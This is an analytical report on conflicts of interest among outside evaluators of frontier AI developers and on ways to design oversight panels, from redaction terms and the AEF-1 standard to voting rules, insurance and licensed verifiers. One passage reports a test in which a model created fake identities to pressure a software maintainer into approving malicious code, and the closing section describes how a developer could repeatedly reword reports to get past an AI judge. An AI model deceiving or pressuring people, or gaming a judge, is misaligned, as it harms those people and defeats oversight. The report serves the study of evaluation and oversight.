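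Some evaluators are businesses. Anthropic works with the consulting firm Accenture as well as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, produces its assessments mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may well make the models safer, but a firm that helps to fix a system has a stake in reporting that the fixes worked.

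Government institutes don't need fees from developers. The UK's AISI belongs to a network of such institutes that completed its first guidance on good evaluation practice in 2026. The European Union's AI Office has published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. METR works with both the British institute and the AI Office, so the opinions of public and private evaluators are not entirely independent of each other.

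A public body can still have an interest in a result. Bot Mutiny reports that during one of the British institute's tests, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm. That may be right, but the institute had an interest in finding none because it had run the test.

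### What they may see and what they may publish

Three recent arrangements show how much the terms of outside evaluation vary. They are described in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and in the news coverage of each.

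| Arrangement | People and time | Access | Developer's power over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff, eleven weeks | Internal test results, data on computing and staffing, about 15 interviews | Could redact any non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records, researchers | May request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
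| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts of earlier runs | May request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

None of these evaluators has full access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce writes that its access is not comparable. Many AI safety researchers therefore think OpenAI's new safety programme falls far short of the promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

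OpenAI also approves the Transluce staff who take part, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Those checks are sensible, but the same power would let a company turn away an evaluator with a reputation for harsh reports. Such evaluators could also be kept out without any refusals if Transluce avoided proposing anyone OpenAI might reject. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes, and it will publish which requests OpenAI granted or refused.

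METR's assessment at Anthropic illustrates how much judgment the work involves. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier rate. Its main measurement was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the same tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. An evaluator with a slight bias could have chosen a different headline number without making an error. METR published the whole range, which limits how much such a bias could mislead readers.

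It isn't clear which number Anthropic would have wanted, since a high one might attract investors but also alarm regulators. It is usually much clearer which conclusion would serve a retained expert's interest.

### Conclusions without the evidence

Developers have more control over the published evidence than over the conclusions. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When METR released the report, it said that the companies had likewise approved which non-public evidence could appear but had no editorial control.

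The contracts partly make up for the redactions by letting evaluators describe them. METR could say that Anthropic had removed evidence and whether METR's findings depended on that evidence. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI.

In Milgrom and Roberts's example of the safety certificates, the regulator could assume the worst about companies that withheld information only because they had no innocent reason to withhold it. AI developers do have such a reason, since some of the missing evidence would help competitors, so a developer can hide an unflattering result among its trade secrets. METR has seen the withheld evidence and takes it into account, which helps its readers, but they have to trust METR's judgment because they can't check it.

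According to Mowshowitz, Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstanding, but it weakens what may be the most useful evidence, given Chiodo's view that auditors mainly need access to people.

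Developers can also change what evaluators examine. Anthropic and METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped the check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic was therefore unlikely to be reacting to a bad verdict from METR, but it presumably knew roughly how it used its own computing power and could have expected an awkward conclusion.

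Developers can also exert control through the timing of publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. Some delay is reasonable because publishing an unrepaired security flaw could help attackers, but an open-ended delay would let a developer postpone disclosure of any problem that was hard to fix.

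The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring disputes over access or redactions to it. The public report can't cover the internal-only models, so the committee will be the only outside reader of those results. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of the organisation under assessment.

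### Rules that evaluators wrote for themselves

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published the AEF-1 standard in December 2025. According to Transluce's *Governance*, the standard contains minimum conditions and a checklist for independent evaluations. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes and criticises its main rules on independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026).

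Under the standard, the developer of the system must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". The evaluator must say whether any staff working on the evaluation also work for the developer or its direct competitors. For equity, the standard requires disclosure, including of any stake a competitor holds in the evaluator. More generally, the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest.

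AEF-1 forbids control and mostly calls for disclosure of other interests. The decision-maker then has to work out what the disclosed interests mean, and most people failed at that task in the experiments with coins and houses.

The Forum went further in September 2026, in an open letter called *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two leading AI researchers, as well as people who work for METR, Transluce and SecureBio. Under the letter's five conditions:

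- Frontier AI companies should not own or govern embedded evaluators or have other significant business with them, and no payment or reward should depend on the findings.
- Companies should embed several organisations and let them report where they disagree with each other and with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms. Redaction should be time-limited and should protect only intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
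- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding after reaching them.
- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The letter bans rewards for particular findings, but even an unpaid evaluator can hope to be invited back, and that hope could influence the findings. Discouraging outcome-based fees, as England does, leaves the same gap.

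Eight weeks after the letter appeared, Transluce announced its pilot with OpenAI, on terms that don't meet the last condition. I don't see much bad faith in this, since Transluce published the terms and said plainly where they fell short.

 It does suggest that evaluators have little bargaining power, even when they have just told the world what they need.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper that recommended standard terms to prevent shopping for auditors, proposes stricter safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose all financial relationships, and people moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait through a cooling-off period. It also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. OpenAI's protocols for its embedded assessors also have sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off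 periods.

The paper grades audits from 1 to 4 by how much they rely on what the company tells the auditors. Level 1 is the best current practice and typically means a time-limited check of one system. Level 4 audits could rule out serious deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Today's evaluators therefore depend on developers for honest information, even if they have no bias of their own.

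### The gaps Bak-Coleman found

Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 leaves out conflicts of interest that scientific journals routinely cover. *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months, whereas AEF-1's employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the developer at the same time. Someone who left the developer last month, or has an unanswered job offer from it, can truthfully answer no.

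In one of the examples, from METR's assessment of Anthropic, a team member had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, and METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment. The answer was correct, which supports Bak-Coleman's point about the question. METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it, and readers know about the conflict only because of that disclosure. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the person received an offer and declined it, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed the person's work.

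The review by a colleague is a real but limited safeguard. A colleague can catch a weak argument in a draft, but is much less likely to notice a question that the conflicted person never asked in an interview.

Two other researchers worked for OpenAI before helping to evaluate it. One consulted for the company, contributed to the safety document for its model GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated that model. The other left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Bak-Coleman found no mention of that recent employment in the report's AEF-1 checklist. A former employee may be loyal to old colleagues or may have left because of a grievance, so it isn't obvious which way these ties would bias an evaluation.

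The rule on control has a similar gap. It covers only the developer under evaluation, so it would not stop another developer from controlling the organisation that evaluates its rival. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and received investment from Anthropic in 2025. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

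Goodfire may have reasons to lean either way. A shareholder that competes with OpenAI could benefit from a harsh assessment. But Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may have refused because it is unusually independent, or it may hope for a better offer, which would give it a reason to be lenient.

Medical guideline panels handle competitors more strictly. Two American heart associations count a panel member's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a competing product. A member with such a tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

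AEF-1's checklist also misses some family ties. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who co-founded an AI company with a sister, gave her the shares, and then used money from their father's charity to set up an organisation to evaluate the company. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal this, although the general duty to disclose conflicts presumably should.

### Friends, donors and shared offices

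Friendships between evaluators and AI company employees are harder to cover with a checklist. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes this in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and argues that METR would probably have to step aside if it followed the independence rules for accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated.

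When Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges also objects to this comparison, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, while a bank can't remove its supervisors. This seems the stronger of the two objections, since METR could resolve the first by choosing staff with fewer friends in the industry.

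In an earlier post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Bak-Coleman traced links among AI companies, charities and the Forum's members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among all three. Many of the evaluators grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good and has given heavily to work on AI's dangers. Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine the same pattern with oil companies and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving". The later post adds that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

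METR's conflict-of-interest policy goes beyond AEF-1's questions. Staff must write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. Bak-Coleman accepts this test but thinks the field's structure might fail it even if each person passes. Recusing individuals would not fix that, since every possible replacement may depend on the same donors.

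These connections also make evaluators less useful as checks on each other. A METR board member was previously a founding adviser to Transluce, and OpenAI chose both organisations. If people in a small community share assumptions about which dangers matter, they are likely to make correlated errors, so OpenAI's four evaluators may supply fewer than four independent opinions.

### Hoping to be invited back

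According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't deal with this conflict of interest. It is hard to see how any disclosure form could, because every evaluator that wants to do the job again has the same interest in keeping its access.

Transluce, for example, starts a six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December 2026. The two organisations intend to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment based on broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce will probably be negotiating those terms with OpenAI while it writes its report on the pilot.

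Developers can bias the evidence by choosing who gets access, even if no evaluator softens a report. Suppose a developer starts with ten sincere evaluators, five lenient and five strict, and each year invites back 90 per cent of the lenient ones but only 60 per cent of the strict ones. After three years, an average of 3.6 lenient and 1.1 strict evaluators would remain, so about 77 per cent of them would be lenient. The developer might not intend this, because it might drop strict evaluators simply for asking for inconvenient documents and arguing over redactions, which they are also more likely to do.

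METR's published reviews show that it is willing to criticise a company that gives it access. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic had expanded METR's access after the May review.

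Both times, however, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, though in May it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. An impartial evaluator would agree if the risk really was low, but so would one that had learned it could safely criticise Anthropic's reasoning as long as it accepted the conclusion. Two reviews aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A case where METR thought a model too dangerous to release would be a better test.

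### Which way the interests pull

The documented ties involve all three sources of bias, and they don't all favour the developer.

| Interest | Source of bias | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| The developer chooses the evaluator and approves its staff | Selection | Toward the developer |
| Hope of future access | Deliberate slanting or allegiance | Toward the developer |
| Job talks with the developer | Deliberate slanting or allegiance | Toward the developer |
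| Friendships and shared offices | Allegiance | Toward the developer |
| Past work for the developer | Allegiance, or a grievance | Either |
| A competitor's stake in the evaluator | Deliberate slanting or allegiance | Against the developer |
| Donors who hold shares in AI companies | Selection or slanting | Depends on the company |
| Donors who fear AI | Selection or slanting | Against developers |

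The last row is the basis for a complaint opposite to Bak-Coleman's, that ties to effective altruism make some evaluators unfair to developers. Donors who believe AI could cause a catastrophe will tend to fund people who agree, and those people are also more likely to apply for the work. Much of the sorting happens before anyone asks for an opinion, as it did with the psychologists who refused to work for the prosecution in capital cases. An evaluator might also find it easier to raise money after an alarming report than a reassuring one.

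The same evaluator can have donors who fear AI and friends who build it, and these two influences won't necessarily cancel out.

These ties are well documented, but nobody has measured their effect on evaluators' findings. The study of coal miners' X-rays had tens of thousands of readings to compare, whereas METR had published only five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports by November 2026, each on a different document or question. Re-checks like those in Gujarat would also be difficult, because a second team at Anthropic or OpenAI would need the developer's permission to see what the first team saw.

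## How should an oversight panel with interested members be set up?

A panel that excluded everyone with ties to an AI developer, its rivals or its donors might have few qualified people left, so a panel may have to include some interested members and limit the harm they can do. Researchers have studied interested members in arbitration and on the committees that advise the US government on new drugs.

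### Arbitrators and the parties who appoint them

In arbitration, the two sides take their dispute to a private tribunal instead of a court. Each side typically appoints one arbitrator and an independent authority appoints the chair, according to *Blind Appointments in Arbitration*. All three are supposed to be neutral, but practitioners agree that arbitrators often lean toward the side that appointed them.

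Past cases can't show why arbitrators favor the party that appointed them, because parties look for arbitrators who already share their views. Puig and Strezhnev (2017), in *Affiliation Bias in Arbitration*, therefore ran survey experiments with arbitration professionals around the world. Participants read about an invented dispute and said how the parties should split the costs of the arbitration. The researchers randomly chose some participants to be told which party had appointed them and hid this from others. Among 266 participants, those who knew which party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other party pay (Puig, *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, Wolters Kluwer).

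Rogers (2023) notes in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator* that the lean appeared even though the participants had almost nothing at stake. But the experiment was about costs, where arbitrators have a lot of discretion, and they might lean less when a contract settles the question. It also tested people one at a time, so it can't show what three arbitrators would decide together, as Puig acknowledges.

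Rogers doubts that real tribunals are very partisan. In two samples of disputes between investors and governments, 78 per cent and about 84 per cent of the tribunals were unanimous. If arbitrators always sided with the party that appointed them, the loser's arbitrator would dissent every time.

Unanimity is weak evidence of impartiality, though. An arbitrator about to be outvoted may agree to a unanimous award in return for lower damages. Rogers also cites a study by Strezhnev in which arbitrators who dissented received fewer later appointments as chair, which gives arbitrators a reason not to dissent. According to another researcher, van den Berg, arbitrators who do dissent in such disputes nearly always favour the party that appointed them. Interested members of an AI panel might likewise sign a unanimous report in return for softer wording.

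Hiding from arbitrators which party appointed them could reduce their allegiance to that party, but the parties would still choose sympathetic arbitrators. One reader of Puig's article added that arbitrators would soon work out who had chosen them, because they would recognise which side's case suited their views.

### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets advice from more than 30 committees of outside experts. The company whose product a committee is considering is called the sponsor. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) compared members' financial ties with 15,739 of their votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

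| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with a member who has no ties | Chance of voting for the sponsor, if it would be 50% without ties |
|---|---|---|
| To the sponsor only | 1.49 times | 60% |
| To the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times (not significant) | 54% |
| On advisory boards for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 83% |

A member who works for several rival companies may depend less on any one of them, or the companies' interests may partly cancel out. But the published p-values suggest that the gap between 1.49 and 1.16 could be due to chance. The study also can't separate allegiance from selection, since a company may invite people onto its advisory board because they already like its products.

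*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand) reviewed 18 studies and found mixed evidence on whether members' ties affect their votes. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings. A quarter of them disclosed financial ties, and those who did had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies may have encouraged people who already liked the drug to speak, but even then the committee heard a slanted sample of opinion. A panel that screens its members should therefore also ask who pays its witnesses.

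Federal rules now bar committee members from meetings that could affect their financial interests, according to *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency.

These results give an AI panel some reason to prefer evaluators who work with several developers over those who depend on one. Working with several developers helps only when their interests differ. If the panel is deciding whether the whole industry needs stricter testing, each developer an evaluator works with may give that evaluator another reason to oppose it.

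### Discussion without a vote

The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology write treatment guidelines with the help of experts who may have worked for drug and device makers. AHA/ACC's *Relationships with Industry and Other Entities* (2025) sets out the rules that let those experts take part without deciding the result:

- At least 51 per cent of the committee writing a guideline must have no relevant ties. Company employees and directors can't join.
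- Members with a relevant tie, including one to the maker of a competing product, may discuss a recommendation but not vote on it.
- Members vote confidentially and in writing, and the published guideline lists who stepped aside.
- The chair may ask anyone who seems to have undue influence to leave the discussion, whether or not that person has a tie.
- Staff check members' disclosures against a federal database of industry payments.

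The rules have gaps. Ties worth $10,000 or less in total don't count as relevant. A separate committee that oversees the process also votes on each finished guideline, and its members can vote regardless of their ties.

These rules would be difficult to apply to AI evaluators, because a tie is also relevant if a member might gain or lose professionally from the result. Hoping to be invited back by a developer would arguably count. If it did, few experienced outside evaluators could vote, and a panel might not find enough members without ties to form a majority.

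### Averages, medians and votes

Suppose five members rate an AI model's safety from 0 to 100. Three neutral members say 45, 50 and 55, and two members with ties to the developer both say 80. The mean is 62, while the median, the middle rating, is 55.

| Answers from the two interested members | Mean of the panel | Median of the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 80 and 80 | 62 | 55 |
| 100 and 100 | 70 | 55 |
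| 80 and 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 and 0 | 46 | 50 |
| None, because they can't vote | 50 | 50 |

Further exaggeration raises the mean but not the median. As long as neutral members are a majority, the median stays between their lowest and highest answers. But if three of the five members had ties to the developer and all said 80, the median would be 80.

With the median, unlike the mean, members with opposite interests cancel out here even when one says 80 and the other says 0. But the median gives little weight to a minority that is right. If the two members who said 80 had seen test results that the others had not, a panel using the median would barely take their answers into account.

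Interested members can still influence the result without a vote. Suppose they argue for 80 and persuade each neutral member to move a fifth of the way toward it. The neutral members now say 52, 56 and 60, so the mean is 56, slightly higher than the median would have been if everyone had voted without talking. The panel could ask members to write down an answer before and after the discussion. This would reveal the shift, though not prevent it, and the panel could ask what new evidence had caused it.

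Interested members can have an even larger effect on a yes-or-no vote. Suppose each neutral member has a 20 per cent chance of approving an unsafe model, independently of the others, and the two interested members approve everything. If approval takes three votes out of five, one mistaken neutral member is enough. The chance of approving an unsafe model is

1 − 0.8³ = 49 per cent

If only the three neutral members vote, a wrong decision requires at least two of them to be wrong, and the chance of that falls to about 10 per cent. The chance is the same if the two interested members always vote in opposite directions, or if approval takes four votes out of five.

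Requiring four votes is risky if the panel has misjudged its members. If all five are honest and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong about any model, the panel would reject 26 per cent of safe models, compared with 6 per cent under a simple majority.

A three-member arbitration tribunal has less protection against error than its size suggests. If each party's arbitrator always votes for that party, the chair decides every case alone. A chair with a 20 per cent chance of error is wrong about twice as often as a majority of three neutral members who each have the same chance of error and err independently. The party-appointed arbitrators can then improve the decision only through what they tell the chair.

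### Mistakes that members share

All these calculations assume that the neutral members make unrelated mistakes. Voting achieves less when members tend to be wrong about the same cases.

A formula shows how much the share of mistaken members varies from case to case:

variance = (1/K) × e(1 − e) × [1 + (K − 1)r]

Here K is the number of members, e is each member's chance of being wrong, and r is the correlation between any two members' errors. The correlation is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. A high variance means that members tend to be wrong in the same cases.

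With e = 0.2, a single member has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If r = 0.5, five members reduce it only to

(1/5) × 0.16 × (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 0.096

Adding more members can never reduce it below 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08.

The variance alone doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong, so the table assumes that when r = 0.5, all members give the same answer in half the cases and judge independently in the other half.

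| Members | Variance, r = 0 | Variance, r = 0.5 | Majority wrong, r = 0 | Majority wrong, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.053 | 0.107 | 10% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.096 | 6% | 13% |
| 11 | 0.015 | 0.087 | 1% | 11% |

With these shared errors, even a huge panel would still be wrong in 10 per cent of cases.

AI judges can share far more of their errors than this. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well 16 small language models could judge whether other models' answers to maths, science and general reasoning questions were right. Each judge could see the correct answer. The best one, Phi-4, was right 89.55 per cent of the time over 64,824 judgments. Among all possible three-member juries from the five best judges, the best jury was right 89.61 per cent of the time, a gain well within the margin of error. If its members had made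 unrelated errors, it would have been right about 97 per cent of the time.

Two of that jury's three members came from the same model family, which may explain some of the overlap. A computer program had marked the original answers, and its occasional errors would also make several judges look wrong at once.

Letting the judges debate made them less accurate. The most accurate debate was between several copies of one model, which were right 87.04 per cent of the time, compared with 87.81 per cent for that model alone. The best debate between different models was more than three percentage points less accurate than its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a simple verdict of right or wrong gives judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confidently wrong can persuade one that had been right.

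Different kinds of evidence may help a panel more than extra votes. One member could repeat the developer's tests, another could read transcripts of the model's behaviour, and another could interview staff. They would be less likely to make the same mistakes than three people reading the same report.

### Comparing five designs

The evidence for each of these designs comes from a different setting, and nobody has compared them with each other.

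| Design | Main evidence | Cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The panel assigns evaluators and pays them from a pool | In Gujarat, false reports of compliance fell from 29% to about 5%, though the reform also included re-checks and bonuses | A levy on developers and staff to run the scheme | There are too few evaluators, or the developer refuses access |
| Evaluators read the evidence blind first | AI judges' scores change with labels, but experts told nothing about their client were no more accurate in one experiment | Someone must remove identifying details | Evaluators recognise the developer |
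| The panel appoints a critic | In three pairings of AI models, critics lowered judges' approval of wrong answers by 7 to 10 points | Another evaluator with full access | The critic knows no more than the panel, or objects to everything |
| A neutral chair sits with members chosen by the parties | Opposing parties revealed more in an experiment when both had a clue, but arbitrators lean toward their appointers | Three members for one neutral vote | The chair makes a mistake, or the members agree on a weak compromise |
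| Interested members discuss but don't vote | Members with ties only to the sponsor voted for it more often in one large drug study | Fewer votes and a search for neutral members | Interested members persuade the others |

The evidence is strongest for the pool, because a randomised trial tested it in a real market. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund AI evaluators. If developers paid this body instead of the evaluators, evaluators would not lose their next fee for writing a harsh report. Paying the evaluators need not be a great obstacle, because assessing five developers twice a year would take about five person-years of work if each assessment were as large as METR's latest one of Anthropic. Finding enough people with the right skills would be harder.

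Blind review is easy for written evidence, such as test transcripts, but much harder for interviews or visits to the developer's offices.

A critic who gains from every rejection will tend to object to everything, as the AI critic did in the debate training experiment. The panel could instead pay critics for each problem it confirms. They might then look for many small problems rather than one serious one, so part of the fee should depend on how serious the problem is.

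Letting the parties choose members makes more sense when both sides are well informed. A developer's nominee can explain why a test failed or what an internal record means, but a public nominee who has never seen such records may be unable to challenge the explanation.

A panel could combine most of these designs, because they apply at different stages. It might assign an evaluator from the pool, have a second evaluator score the transcripts blind, and give both reports to a critic. Interested members could then answer questions before the neutral members vote. This would protect against more kinds of bias than any one design, but each stage takes time, and a developer about to release a model would press the panel to skip some.

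### Licensed verifiers

In late 2026, members of the US Congress were considering several proposals for outside checks on AI developers, none of which was law. One approach would have private bodies, called independent verification organisations, check under a government licence whether developers meet safety standards. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the policy writer Dean Ball, among others. Supporters argue that private verifiers would understand the technology better than government agencies, and that competition would keep their methods up to date.

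The institute objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own verifiers. It finds this flaw in several recent proposals, including the July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers. California's legislature did not pass a similar bill. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help companies defend themselves in court but would not fully protect them.

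The objection is strong. The pollution auditors in Gujarat had certificates too, and many still reported what the factories wanted. A licence deters cheating only if the government can discover that a verifier has been lenient, which may not happen until a model causes harm.

But licensing can work without developers choosing their verifiers. A government could license five organisations and assign one to each developer at random. That would keep private verifiers' expertise and remove only their competition for customers, which rewards leniency.

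Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House's AI task force also relied on frontier developers to hire their own outside safety auditors, and gave them until December 31, 2026 to do so. A tight deadline favours auditors the developers already know.

### Insurers

The Institute for Law & AI prefers mandatory liability insurance. Unlike an auditor, an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. The institute's blog compares this with fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours but gets no reward for that. A company that insures the whole street saves money on every house, so it has more reason to pay for the improvement.

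Developers would still choose their insurers, and a developer that asked five insurers for a price would tend to choose one that had underestimated the risk. But an insurer that underestimates risk will lose money if disasters are frequent enough, while an auditor who does so may just gain customers.

For AI, the worst disasters may be too rare and too large for this to work well. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, of which the insurer would pay at most $1 billion. A safety measure that halves the chance would save the public $500 million on average but the insurer only $5 million. If the measure cost the developer $50 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to insist on it, even though it would be worth ten times its cost to the public. Insurers may also go years without a disaster, and so without learning whether they have judged the risk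 correctly.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* gives another reason for doubt. Insurers can't see which AI models their customers use, how they use them, or whether the safety controls customers describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still did not develop checks that would have let them make customers safer instead of just charging them for the risk. These examples are about businesses that use AI, but a law could force the few frontier developers to open their records to insurers. Insurers would then need their own skilled evaluators, so insurance would not remove the shortage of them.

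### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would use government staff instead. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline in November 2026. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, they promise safety requirements, incident reporting, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues report that, under the later draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use or release. The MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act would rely on private verifiers.

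Government evaluators would not depend on developers for money or for being invited back, two of the main interests that could bias private evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) also argues that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from nothing.

The institute's analysis also shows how a shortage of staff could weaken government testing. It examined a proposal to require a government test before each release, without giving the testers power to block a model. If the testers missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a developer could benefit from answering questions slowly. Extending the deadline by however long the developer took to provide information would remove that advantage.

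Government evaluators can also come under political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A president may prefer reassuring results when trying to help American companies beat foreign rivals, or alarming ones when in a dispute with a particular company. Giving evaluators fixed terms and publishing their conclusions before political officials could edit them would both help.

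Friendship and job offers could still influence evaluators who spend every day in a developer's offices. Rotating them among companies and requiring cooling-off periods would reduce these risks, though both might make it harder to recruit evaluators.

Hashim and colleagues think the draft's biggest problem is how long it would take to come into effect. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months. Until then, a panel would have to rely on the developers' voluntary arrangements.

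### Where the comparison with courts breaks down

Lessons from courts depend on somebody wanting to prove the other side wrong. When a developer asks to release a model, the people it might harm often don't know they are at risk, and a competitor may not want to draw attention to dangers its own models share. The panel therefore has to set up and fund an opponent. Otherwise, rules about cross-examination or burden of proof will have little effect, because nobody will use them.

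The developer also controls most of the evidence. A court can order a party to hand over documents or allow a test, and can punish it for refusing, but a voluntary panel can only request cooperation.

Random assignment is also harder, because it needs a large pool. In Gujarat, an auditor who lost one factory as a client could look for work at hundreds of others. With only about five frontier developers, an evaluator who offends one could lose a fifth of the market. Drawing an evaluator at random from a pool of five would stop a developer from picking its favourite, but the developer could still get to know all five and offer them jobs.

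AI evaluators could ease the shortage, because a panel can copy and rerun them. A panel can give a fresh copy of an AI judge the same file with a different developer's name, whereas a court can't make an expert forget who hired them. The panel can also test the judge on cases with known answers before using it. In a similar test, Laddha and colleagues told their judges to behave in different ways. Instructions to be lenient lowered one small model's accuracy from about 87 to 77 per cent, but barely affected a stronger one. A panel could use such a test to reject judges that are easy to sway.

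Copying also creates a danger that courts don't face, because a developer that can get a copy of the judge can practise on it. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 5 per cent of reports on an unsafe model, depending on how the developer words them. A developer that tried 20 wordings in private would have a 64 per cent chance of finding one that the judge approved. It would be doing the same thing as a litigant who shops for experts, but without paying their fees, and no one outside the company would know how many versions had failed. The panel could make this harder by keeping its choice of judge secret, changing judges often and having the judge read the original test records instead of the developer's report.
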